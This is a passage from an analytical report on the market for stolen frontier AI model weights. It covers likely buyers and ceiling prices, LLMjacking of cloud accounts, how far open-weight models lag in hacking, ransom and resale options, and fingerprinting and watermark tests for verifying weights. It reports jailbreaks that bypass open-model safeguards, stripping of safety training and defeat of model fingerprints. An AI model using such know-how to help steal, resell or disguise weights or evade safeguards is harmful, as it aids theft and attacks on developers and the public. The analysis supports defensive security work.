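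This shows that an intruder can get AI chips as well as access to a model, but running a frontier model would be much harder. LiteLLM mostly passes requests on to other models, and ITmedia doesn't say what the chips were used for. The largest chip sold under the RTX 6000 name has 96 gigabytes of memory, so the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would need at least seven, with fast connections between them. Cloud companies ration the bigger eight-chip servers more strictly, and a sudden request for several of them from a retailer's account would look odd.

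Google's later report, *The Rise of LLMJacking*, came out on 2 November 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). The report lists "GPU hardware provisioning" (setting up AI chips) among the ways criminals profit from stolen cloud accounts. But most of the cases that news outlets have described from it involve models the cloud company already offers. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one intruder ran AI agents and public gateways in victims' accounts, but the gateways gave access to several existing frontier models under a new brand name.

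Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total before victims cut off access. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* contrasts these sudden spikes with cryptojacking, which secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency and consumes resources gradually. Running a private model on one stolen server would be closer to cryptojacking. At the assumed rent, it would add $768 a day to the victim's bill, which a large company might overlook for weeks.

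Stolen computing power therefore weakens the objection that criminals couldn't afford to run a frontier model. It does less to create demand for stolen weights, because an intruder who controls a company's cloud account can often use Claude or Gemini immediately through that account, without uploading a terabyte of files. He would upload stolen weights only if he needed the privacy of his own copy or a model that the cloud company didn't offer.

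A buyer who ran the weights on a hacked computer would also risk their discovery. If the computer's owner noticed the intrusion, investigators could copy the disks, recognise the model and inform its developer. That could expose the theft and end any chance of a discreet resale, whereas someone running a free model would only have to find another server.

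## Who would buy, and how much they could pay

Running a stolen frontier model would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, so a buyer would have to gain more than that from it before the weights were worth anything to him. The most he would rationally pay is his ceiling price. It depends on how much more the stolen model is worth to him than the best alternative, how much more it costs to run, and how long he has before something equally good becomes available:

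*ceiling price = (extra value per month − extra running cost per month) × months until an equal alternative appears*

If the monthly figures change, the buyer adds up each month's difference instead. The formula leaves out the risks of arrest and of buying a fake, both of which would lower the price.

Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen model is worth $100,000 a month more to a gang than the free model it would otherwise use, and costs $20,000 a month more to run. The gang gains $80,000 a month, so if an equally good free model comes out after four months, the most it would pay for the stolen one is $320,000, rising to $960,000 if the free model takes twelve months.

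The buyer benefits only from the time between getting the model working and free models catching up. If free models are four months behind, the developer released the stolen model two months before the sale, and setup takes another month, the buyer has one month of advantage left. The gang's maximum price then falls from $320,000 to $80,000. A thief with only one interested buyer might get much less than the maximum, because they would have little bargaining power.

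How much a buyer would pay for a stolen model depends on how much more it would help them than the best alternative. A gang that makes $1 million a month with the help of AI would pay nothing for a stolen model if a free one helped it just as much.

### How soon a free model is as good

Open-weight models are the main competition for stolen weights because they offer the same privacy and freedom from the developer's control. Some criminals are already interested in them. In the Bitsight survey described by Help Net Security, mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply during 2026. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied, and some removed the safety training themselves. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said hackers on Russian-language forums were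 discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

The price of stolen weights therefore depends heavily on how far free, open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag as the time between the release of a new open-weight model and that of the first closed model that did as well on the same tests.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many tests of general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses a different general index and looks at individual models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured only hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave the models 70 short exercises and some longer attacks to carry out on simulated company networks.

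Three more estimates concern hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* relies on a version of Epoch's index limited to hacking. Kommersant reports the widest range, which comes from researchers at Positive Technologies and ITMO University, but doesn't explain how they arrived at it.

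| Source | What it covers | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | 64 days when it came out in November 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking, 2026 | About 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
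| Kommersant, on Positive Technologies and ITMO | Hacking | 5 to 13 months |

Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1 in general ability 64 days after Anthropic released Fable. Someone who bought Fable's stolen weights on release day would have had that long before a free model caught up, so at the example's $80,000 a month, the weights would have been worth about $170,000. But the lag varies a lot. Amazon's open-weight Ergo came out 175 days after the closed model it matched.

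AISI had found that open-weight models lagged closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Barry's later figure is a reason for caution, although it comes from different tests. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

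Public tests may make free models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong by people who run their own test, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's figure, the gap would be nearer eight months than four. The post also mentions that outside companies hosting open-weight models may run them badly and lower their scores, which would overstate the gap.

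None of these estimates fits every buyer. A fraudster who only needs convincing emails can already get them from a free model, so the lag for him is zero, even if free models are far behind at hacking.

### Beginners, and the people who sell to them

Beginners would pay nothing for the weights. They mostly want fraudulent messages, simple malicious code and answers to questions, and few own anything more powerful than an ordinary computer. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found a copy of WormGPT advertised for $15 or $50 a month, and most people who registered at another service of that name never paid. Beginners can also get free help from uncensored models that anyone can download, and some forums have threads ranking these models.

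The sellers of criminal chatbots have more use for a stolen model. They already have customers and ways to take payment, and some of those customers want a strong model that doesn't refuse, which stolen weights would offer. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that let vetted security professionals use their models for hacking tasks the ordinary versions would block. ReliaQuest saw forum users asking how to get accounts with this access. One user claimed to have paid $500, and a seller who had started at $140 raised his price to as much as $600, citing "high demand". ReliaQuest could not fully verify these claims, but the prices are the nearest thing to a market price for a frontier model with fewer restrictions.

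A few hundred dollars per customer could cover the cost of a server if there were enough customers. If each paid $50 a month more for the stolen model than for an ordinary criminal chatbot, a seller would need about 460 customers to cover rent of $23,000 a month, and more to pay the thief. The service with 200 paying customers would lose money. Some services have more customers, or claim to, but they can also buy stolen accounts and discounted keys, which need no server.

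Sellers would also have trouble advertising, because customers would pay extra only if they believed they were getting a stolen frontier model, and publicly advertising it as one would alert the developer.

### Fraud and ransomware gangs

Fraud gangs spend most of their AI money on software that surrounds the model. ReliaQuest found face-swapping software on sale for $800 and complete, custom-built AI products for $1,500 to more than $8,000. One forum user wanted help building an AI call centre and received many offers. A frontier model might handle a difficult victim better than a free model would, but that probably isn't worth $23,000 a month in rent to most gangs. North Korean workers who take remote jobs under false identities use ordinary commercial and open-source AI, and the extortion group ShinyHunters reportedly does too.

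A ransomware gang could gain more, because its income comes from breaking into networks. The median ransom reported by Coveware was $150,000, so a model that brought in one more payment of that size every six weeks would be worth about $100,000 a month.

The best evidence on whether a frontier model could do that comes from a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best completed it six or seven times in ten.

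An attacker can make up part of this difference by trying again. AISI estimated that one long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But nobody was defending the simulated network. At a real company, each failed attempt might set off an alarm, so a model that succeeds most of the time could be worth far more than one that succeeds occasionally, especially to a gang that attacks well-defended companies.

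It is less clear that the difficulty of breaking in limits a gang's income. Access to a company's network usually costs under $1,000, and most victims of data theft refuse to pay, however the thieves got the data. Few criminals seem to let AI run their attacks. Positive Technologies and ITMO examined 55 documented cases involving AI in cyberattacks, and Kommersant reports that models acted alone or nearly alone in only five, some of which were legal searches for flaws or tests that went out of control. A successful gang with a technical staff might pay a few hundred thousand dollars for a frontier model, but most gangs would probably do better to spend the money on access and people.

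### Spyware firms and exploit brokers

Firms that sell exploits would have a more obvious use for a stolen model, because frontier models are unusually good at writing them. AISI and CAISI also tested this ability on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The Decoder reports that the leading American models took full control in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so in none. The institutes had switched off the American models' external safeguards, which a stolen copy would not include, so the result is a fair guide to what a thief would have.

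GLM-5.3 came out soon afterwards and is considerably more capable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test on the same set of Chrome flaws. Z.ai ran the test and chose which models to compare.

Independent researchers have since tested the model on the Firefox browser, whose maker, Mozilla, publishes security fixes before they reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from those fixes to the flaws and produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A user who merely opened the attacker's web page could have lost files and saved passwords. An exploit firm can do this with a free model, so it would pay for a stolen one only to find harder flaws or to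 find flaws sooner.

Crowdfense offers up to about $3 million for a browser exploit. If a stolen model let a firm produce one more exploit at that price every three months, the model would be worth about $1 million a month. Renting enough servers to run even a very large model would cost little more than a tenth of that. The model would be worth less if several firms had one, because more exploits would be on sale and their prices would fall.

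Spyware firms and brokers would have little trouble getting hardware. They are registered companies with engineers, and a security firm renting AI servers doesn't look suspicious. But a firm that sells to Western governments could lose all its customers if anyone found the stolen model. A broker such as Operation Zero, which bought Peter Williams's stolen tools and is already under American sanctions, has less to lose.

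### AI companies that have fallen behind

An AI company with a weaker model could run stolen weights on servers it already has. It could offer the stolen model to customers, study it, or use it to improve its own. Legal risk would stop most established companies, and those willing to break rules can use distillation, which is cheaper.

A company can distil a rival's model just by opening accounts with the rival and collecting a very large number of answers, without breaking in or finding a thief. It can sell or publish the resulting model under its own name, and proving that it copied a competitor is much harder than matching a stolen file to the original.

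But the copy may be incomplete. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, of training it on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed models on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but it scored 32 per cent on the Chrome flaws, against 76 per cent for the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that this kind of training, called distillation, explains the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few answers about hacking to copy. This is plausible, but it depends on an unproven accusation, and Moonshot may instead have put less effort into the model's hacking skills.

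Distillation may also be getting cheaper. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw in how OpenAI's service condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, from one model to another. These traces are valuable to someone copying a model because they contain the steps as well as the result.

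A company that trains its own model on another model's answers would get more from stolen weights than from a public service. It could remove the stolen model's refusals and collect as many answers as its servers could produce, including answers about hacking, without an account that a provider could close. It could then release only the model it had trained on those answers. This is probably the most valuable use a commercial buyer could make of the weights, and the easiest to hide.

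Selling direct use of the stolen model looks less profitable, because customers who want a cheap substitute for Claude can already use an open model legally. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and other tasks that had brought Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year.

### States and the $100 million estimate

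Banerjee guesses that states might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but he also gives reasons why the weights may have little financial value. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, a buyer gets only a couple of months' advantage. The buyer also can't make money by offering the model to the public, and would learn little from the weights about how to build the next one.

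Banerjee allows for some exceptions to the last point. If the developer had trained the model on internal documents, a thief might learn its methods by asking the model about them. A reader of his post doubted that current models contain much information about how their developers trained them. Banerjee also thinks a thief able to steal the weights would probably have taken many of the developer's secret methods too, and a state might pay for those even if it placed little value on the weights.

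His reasons are strong for a model already on sale. To justify paying $100 million for four months of use, a state would have to gain $25 million a month after running costs, enough to buy five Android break-ins a month at Crowdfense's top price. A state that wants an ordinary frontier model can use one through a front company or download a slightly older equivalent.

Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy. This seems too strict, since it would rule out almost every state without a frontier developer. A security service could use a stolen model to search intercepted messages or look for flaws in foreign software, and might not want an American company to see its requests. A few servers would be enough for that. But an open-weight model offers the same privacy, so the state would be paying only for the stolen model's advantage in quality.

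### Models the public can't use

The argument that free models make stolen weights nearly worthless is much weaker if the developer has withheld the model or some of its abilities. Banerjee accepts this for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He imagines a future OpenAI model, used only inside the company, that makes its research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal the model to catch up. No product on sale would be a substitute, and the model could be worth far more than $100 million to that country.

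Developers withheld hacking abilities in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations that defend software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the model could build attacks from fixes that a software maker has published but many users have not installed. It built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Each of those Windows attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits with their safeguards off, but fewer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of such work.

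In April, the stolen weights of Mythos Preview would have given someone abilities that weren't available from a free model or an ordinary stolen account. Stolen weights of a model on general sale would also have some of this extra value, because the developer's filters block requests to use such abilities through ordinary accounts. The trade in vetted accounts somewhat reduces the advantage of having the weights.

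The advantage did not last long. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

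Fasano and colleagues published their analysis through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if people think its rival's models are dangerous. They don't claim that GLM-5.3 fully matches Mythos Preview. Even so, a wait of about half a year fits independent estimates of the lag in hacking ability. A thief who took the model before Anthropic announced it would have had somewhat longer.

A withheld model is therefore worth more mainly because each month of use is worth more. The buyer has about as long to use its hacking abilities as he would with any other frontier model, but during that time he can do things almost nobody else can. Defenders with the same model reduce this value by fixing flaws the buyer could have used. Participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

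Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the withheld abilities were as dangerous as many people feared. He had argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden change in risk. After a wave of serious flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this, though he admitted he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since someone with a Firefox exploit still has to get victims to open a malicious page.

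If Lambert is right, many buyers would earn less from a withheld model than its reputation suggests. But his argument is about a model that everyone has, including defenders. A single buyer who secretly had the model could profit more, because software makers would not know which flaws to fix first.

### Who has both the money and the hardware

The table below applies the formula to each type of buyer. The monthly values are guesses, and only the rents come from earlier arithmetic, at $4 per chip-hour. The table allows four months for general uses and six for hacking. It assumes that the AI company uses ten sets of servers and has sales of $50 million a month, which a better model would raise by a tenth. The state's $10 million a month is twice Crowdfense's top price for an Android break-in.

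| Buyer | Extra value a month | Extra running cost a month | Months | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | $50 | $23,000 | 4 | Nothing |
| Criminal AI service with 1,000 customers | $50,000 | $23,000 | 4 | $108,000 |
| Fraud gang | $10,000 | $23,000 | 4 | Nothing |
| Ransomware gang | $100,000 | $23,000 | 6 | $462,000 |
| Spyware firm or exploit broker | $1 million | $117,000 | 6 | $5.3 million |
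| Lagging AI company | $5 million | $1.17 million | 4 | $15.3 million |
| State | $10 million | $117,000 | 6 | $59 million |

Different guesses could easily change any of the large figures by a factor of ten. The ranking of buyers is more reliable, because those who could get the most out of a frontier model also have the servers and engineers to run it. States, exploit firms and AI companies could afford the weights and run them. A rich ransomware gang or a very large criminal AI service might barely manage both, but only if the thief accepted about the price of a few of Williams's cheaper contracts, or less.

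The wealthy buyers have little reason to look for weights on a criminal forum. A state can recruit an employee, send its own hackers or ask a broker. Brokers such as Operation Zero advertise publicly but deal with sellers privately, as happened with Williams. An AI company would want as few people as possible to know about the purchase, although Lapsus$ claims to have sold Mercor's data to Chinese companies after offering it openly.

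Ransomware gangs and sellers of criminal chatbots use forums, but the products they are known to buy there cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Forum surveys such as ReliaQuest's and Bitsight's are therefore good evidence that ordinary criminals are content with free models and stolen accounts. They provide very little evidence of what a broker or a foreign intelligence service would pay, because neither would post a request where a security firm could read it.

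## How a thief could sell the weights and prove they are real

The buyers who could pay the most for stolen weights rarely look for them on criminal forums, and many thieves would not know how to reach them. A thief might therefore demand a ransom from the developer, auction the file, rent out access to the model or keep it for his own crimes. The incomes in the table are rough estimates based on prices for exploits, company data and AI accounts, because nobody has recorded any income from stolen frontier weights.

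| Option | Likely income | Speed | Risk of arrest | Control over copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom from the developer | Probably nothing, possibly millions | Days to weeks | High, because the victim knows at once | Thief keeps a copy, whatever he promises |
| One private sale to a broker or state | Hundreds of thousands to tens of millions | Weeks, or longer with instalments | Lower, until the buyer talks or resells | Shared with the buyer |
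| Forum auction | Often nothing, otherwise tens or hundreds of thousands | About a week | High, because police read forums | Shared with the winner |
| Renting out use | Tens of thousands a month at best, before server costs | Months | Grows with every customer | Thief has the only stolen copy |
| Private use | Depends on his other crimes | Months | Lowest | Thief has the only stolen copy |

### Demanding a ransom

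The developer probably has more to lose if the weights spread than most buyers have to gain from them. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead researcher of the RAND study, said the weights were worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars. He was describing what a thief would save on computing, data and staff. The developer would not lose that amount, because it would still have the model and most of its customers. Its losses would come from what people did with the copies, and from the lawsuits and regulation that followed.

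A ransom makes sense for the developer only if paying makes the weights less likely to spread:

*highest sensible ransom = loss if the weights spread × reduction in the chance that they spread*

Suppose the loss would be $500 million. The developer could sensibly pay up to $50 million if paying cut the chance of that loss from 60 to 50 per cent, but only up to $5 million if it cut the chance to 59 per cent. The developer can't tell which case applies, because it can't check whether the thief has deleted his copies or already sold one. According to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review*, no payment has ever produced deletion that anyone could verify. An American developer also couldn't legally pay a thief who was under US sanctions.

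Large companies sometimes pay a lot to get their systems working again. Veeam describes two casino companies that ransomware gangs attacked within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, and the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of disruption. Someone who has only copied a model has no such leverage, because the original still works. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attempt by criminals to gain that leverage over AI companies with ENCFORGE, a program built to destroy AI model files. Destroying the files would do little harm to a developer with good backups, and the attacker doesn't need to take a copy to do it.

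The thief's remaining threat is to release the weights for free, as TeamPCP threatened to do with Mistral's code. Among Coveware's clients, 15 per cent of victims of pure data theft paid a ransom. If a developer were equally likely to pay, the ransom would have to be about $6.7 million to be worth as much on average as a private sale for $1 million. However, about three-quarters of Coveware's cases involved organisations with 11 to 10,000 employees, and few of them can have lost anything like a frontier model. A leading AI developer might be more willing to pay, or much less willing because governments would be following the case.

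A ransom demand also alerts the developer to the theft. The developer can then question everyone who had access, warn companies that rent out servers, and release its next model sooner, which lowers the price other buyers would pay.

### Selling the file, renting it out or keeping it

A private sale probably offers the best combination of income and secrecy. Peter Williams received at least $1.3 million this way, and his employer took two and a half years to notice, though he ended up in prison. But a thief who approaches strangers risks contacting an undercover agent. A foreign intelligence service that works out who he is may threaten to expose him instead of paying.

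Bidders in a forum auction could push up the price, but only if several of them had the money to buy a frontier model and the hardware to run it. The developer would probably see the offer too.

Renting out the model keeps it scarce, because customers never receive the file. They also don't need much proof, because they can pay for a day's use and see whether the model does what they want. But the thief has to keep servers running, at about $23,000 a month each. He also leaves investigators payment records, hosting accounts and a service they can query. If the stolen model had not yet been released, Banerjee expects that the developer would respond to a public rental service by releasing its own best model at a lower price than the thief's.

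Keeping the model for private use avoids most of these risks, but it is profitable only if the thief already has a business that a better model would improve. He could also use the model and sell copies. For a ransomware gang, the main drawback of selling would be the added risk of arrest, while a spyware firm might also create a competitor by selling.

### Proof without giving the model away

Anyone selling information has difficulty proving its value. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has got it for nothing. Arrow was writing about research, but a thief selling model weights has the same problem. If he hands over all of them as proof, the buyer has no reason to pay.

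Model weights are easier to demonstrate than most information, because a buyer can set the model difficult tasks and judge its answers without seeing the weights. But the answers show only that the seller has access to the model. A fraudster could pass the buyer's questions to the developer's official service and send back the answers, much as Kriminal does with Grok. Comparing the answers would not expose the fraud, because they would come from the real model.

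A seller without the weights would find it harder to fake possession by passing along answers from an unreleased model, since ordinary customers have no access to it. But Fortune (2026) reported that members of an online group had used Claude Mythos without permission in April, when Anthropic was offering it only to selected organisations. A seller who supplies convincing answers from a restricted model could therefore have only a borrowed or stolen login. The buyer would also have few reliable answers to compare them with.

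Operation Zero dealt with this problem by paying Williams after confirming that his code worked. Williams had to trust the broker to pay, and the broker had a reason to pay because Williams could supply more tools. An employee who could steal each new model would be in a similar position. A hacker who had broken in once would have nothing else to offer, so a broker would lose little by taking the weights and refusing to pay.

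### What fakes do to the price

A buyer who can't tell good offers from bad ones will pay less for all of them. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains this effect with used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad, or "lemons", but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find the price too low and stop selling. The average quality falls, the price falls with it, and in the worst case nobody sells anything.

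Suppose a gang would pay $400,000 for genuine weights and thinks one offer in 20 is real. If a fake is worth nothing, the most it should pay for an untested offer is $20,000. A thief with the real model would probably refuse and look for a broker. If enough thieves did the same that only one offer in 100 was real, that maximum would fall to $4,000. Criminal buyers have good reason to be suspicious, since sellers have already passed off ordinary models as special ones under the name WormGPT.

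This affects forums more than private sales, because a broker or state can pay engineers to test a model and make part of the payment depend on the results. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, noted that economists had since used analysis like his to explain many institutions, especially types of contracts. Such analysis could also explain Williams's instalment contracts.

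### Reputation, samples and middlemen

Akerlof gave guarantees, brand names and licences as examples of institutions that help buyers who can't judge quality. Criminals have rough equivalents, such as a seller's reputation. A forum member with years of successful sales would lose future business if he cheated, so he is safer to deal with than a stranger. Reputation protects buyers least when the goods are very valuable, because someone who normally earns a few thousand dollars a sale might give up his reputation for $400,000.

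Reputation also can't enforce a promise that customers can't check. Coveware reports that before the 2024 police operation against LockBit, many legal and security advisers recommended paying the gang because it had a strong financial interest in keeping its promise to delete stolen data. When victims' data didn't appear online, they took this as evidence that the gang had deleted it, but the gang had kept it.

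A buyer can examine a sample before he pays, but it proves only that the seller has the sample. A list of files may come from an old leak, and part of a model doesn't prove that the seller has the rest. A sample large enough to prove that would be nearly the whole model.

A middleman can hold the money until the buyer confirms that the file works. Some forums offer this service, which helps with simple goods such as logins. With weights, the middleman might not be able to tell whether the buyer had received a frontier model or a good free one. If he handled the file, he could keep a copy. He could also steal the money or be working for the police.

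### The seller's record and the file

Like a buyer, an investigator assessing a claimed sale has to work out whether the weights are real, but the investigator can often ask the developer for help. The investigator can reasonably start with easy checks that might expose a fake and leave the harder technical comparisons until later.

Buyers can easily check a seller's history, but it rarely shows whether the offer is real. TechRadar's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* describes a September 2026 offer from a seller called "mrwho", who claimed to have hacked Mistral again and to be selling its complete source code. His account was less than a month old, with four posts and a reputation score of 30, yet it displayed the rank "GOD User". He wanted payment only in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide transactions, and tried to move buyers to private chats. He could have been a scammer,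 a broker acting for someone else, or an experienced criminal using a new name.

His sample, a list of 339 files, was more informative. At least four of the project names had already appeared in a sample from TeamPCP's theft in May. TechRadar suggests checking for files or passwords dated after 12 May, which would support the claim of a second break-in. If there are none, the seller is more likely to be reselling the old data. Mistral said it had found no evidence of a new break-in but did not say whether the code was genuine. Veeam warns that extortionists exaggerate how much they have stolen, reuse old data and impersonate other groups, so an investigator looking at supposed model weights should also ask for something that no earlier leak or published model contains.

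File size can rule out many fakes. A 14-gigabyte file, for example, can't contain a trillion-parameter model. A file of the right size may still be fake, because some free models take up terabytes too. The investigator can next check the structure, such as the number of layers and the dimensions of each block of weights. If these match a published model exactly, the file is probably that model under another name.

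If the developer cooperates, it can compare the file with the original. An unaltered copy will match exactly, so no statistical test is needed. But the developer might prefer not to confirm a theft publicly, so its silence shouldn't count as evidence that the file is fake.

### Recognising a model that someone has altered

A thief may have compressed the weights or trained them further, in which case the file no longer matches the original number for number. Researchers have developed "fingerprints", measurable properties that remain similar after such changes. Some use the weights themselves, others the values the model computes while processing text. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of these methods, describes a common way to compare two fingerprints, each written as a list of numbers:

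*similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)*

Here *a* is the original model's fingerprint and *b* is the suspect model's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two lists, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of each list's overall size. The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Investigators can set the threshold for a match by measuring how similar unrelated models are.

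*SELF* (2025) recognises related models using characteristic values calculated from their weights. In a test on 65 models, it recognised 97.9 per cent of related models when the threshold allowed one per cent of unrelated ones to match by mistake. Two rival methods, HuRef-ICS and REEF, recognised 88.8 and 62.7 per cent. SELF's main failure was a model whose makers had mixed in only a small share of another model's weights. The largest model family in the test had 14 billion parameters, so the error rates might differ for a frontier model with a trillion or more.

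### Tests that use only the answers

Often the investigator can't get the file and can only send questions to the seller's service. *SetPrint* (2026) identifies a model by how its answers change when the questions contain typing errors. The method uses four questions, each in its original form and four misspelled versions, and collects ten answers to each of the five. That makes 200 answers per model, few enough for an investigator to collect while posing as a customer.

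*CertClaim* (2026) gives error rates for five tests of this general kind, measured on services that claimed to run a coding assistant on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Some did, and others had secretly substituted a different model.

| Test | Genuine services wrongly flagged (95% interval) | Substitutes caught with at most 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MET | 11.1% (3.1–26.1%) | 100% |
| LLMmap | 19.4% (8.2–36.0%) | 74% |
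| KBF | 0% (0–9.7%) | 86% |
| IRIS | 0% (0–9.7%) | 86% |
| AgentProv | 66.7% (47.2–82.7%) | 0% |

The intervals are wide because most tests covered only 36 genuine services, and AgentProv covered only 30. MET's scores separated all the genuine services from all the substitutes, so its false alarms came from its choice of threshold. An investigator who could adjust the threshold using known examples would have made no mistakes on this sample, but adjusting it is harder with a model that only its developer can run.

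A seller may also use the real model for some answers and a cheaper one for the rest. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by measuring how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, compared with a typical answer from that model. Ordinary service options, such as how much randomness is allowed, shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stay unusual. The test wrongly flagged at most 6.9 per cent of samples from each of 26 honest services. When one answer in ten came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test needs the claimed model's probabilities, so the developer would usually have to run it for a closed model.

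Some services also report token probabilities. Further training and compression change most of a model's weights, so these probabilities can reveal a difference that the text does not show. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) suggests that one question and one token of output may be enough to detect many such changes. But the probabilities vary somewhat between runs of the same model, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compares them across hardware and software setups. A small mismatch could mean only that the thief uses different chips from the developer.

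None of the tests that rely on answers can distinguish a stolen copy from a service that forwards questions to the developer. The developer may be able to tell them apart by sending distinctive questions to the suspicious service and checking whether they arrive at its own service.

### Hidden markers

Developers can also make a model easier to recognise by training a hidden marker into it. The simplest kind is Banerjee's secret phrase, which makes the model give a particular response. Anyone who finds the phrase may be able to train the response away, so researchers have tried to make markers less obvious.

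*EverTracer* (2025) further trains a model on a chosen set of news texts, then checks whether a suspect model shows signs of having learned them. It does this by comparing the original texts with versions that have about 30 per cent of their tokens replaced. *KinGuard* (2026) also trains the model on special texts, but measures how well the model continues from the first half of each one. Both methods rely on statistical evidence, so a thief has no single suspicious answer to find. Both papers tested models with only seven or eight billion parameters, and neither shows that a frontier developer uses such a marker.

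Finding a marker is strong evidence that the weights came from the stolen model, if unrelated models don't show the same marker. Not finding one is weaker evidence that they came from elsewhere, because *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that a determined holder of the weights could defeat most existing fingerprints with little loss of quality.

### Whether the price fits, and how to combine the evidence

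The asking price is the weakest check on whether the weights are real. Someone offering a "frontier model" to anyone for $200 is probably selling an account or a free model, since a thief who sold the real weights that way would ruin their scarcity for very little money. But a price of $25,000 could be genuine if the thief knew no brokers and wanted to sell quickly. A price of $50 million isn't evidence that the weights are real, because a scammer can ask for any amount.

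An offer that passes a good test can still be unlikely to be genuine if most offers are fake. Suppose one offer in 100 is genuine, and a test of the model's answers accepts every genuine model and 14 per cent of fakes, roughly KBF's performance in *CertClaim*. Out of 100 offers, the real one and about 14 fakes would pass, so an offer that passed would have about a 7 per cent chance of being genuine.

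Now suppose the investigator also compares the weights, using a test that recognises 98 per cent of genuine copies and wrongly accepts one per cent of fakes. An offer that passed both tests would have about an 87 per cent chance of being genuine, assuming that the tests' errors are independent and that none of the fakes forwards questions to the real model. The investigator therefore needs evidence from the file, even if the chatbot seems convincing.

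### What a private sale would leave behind

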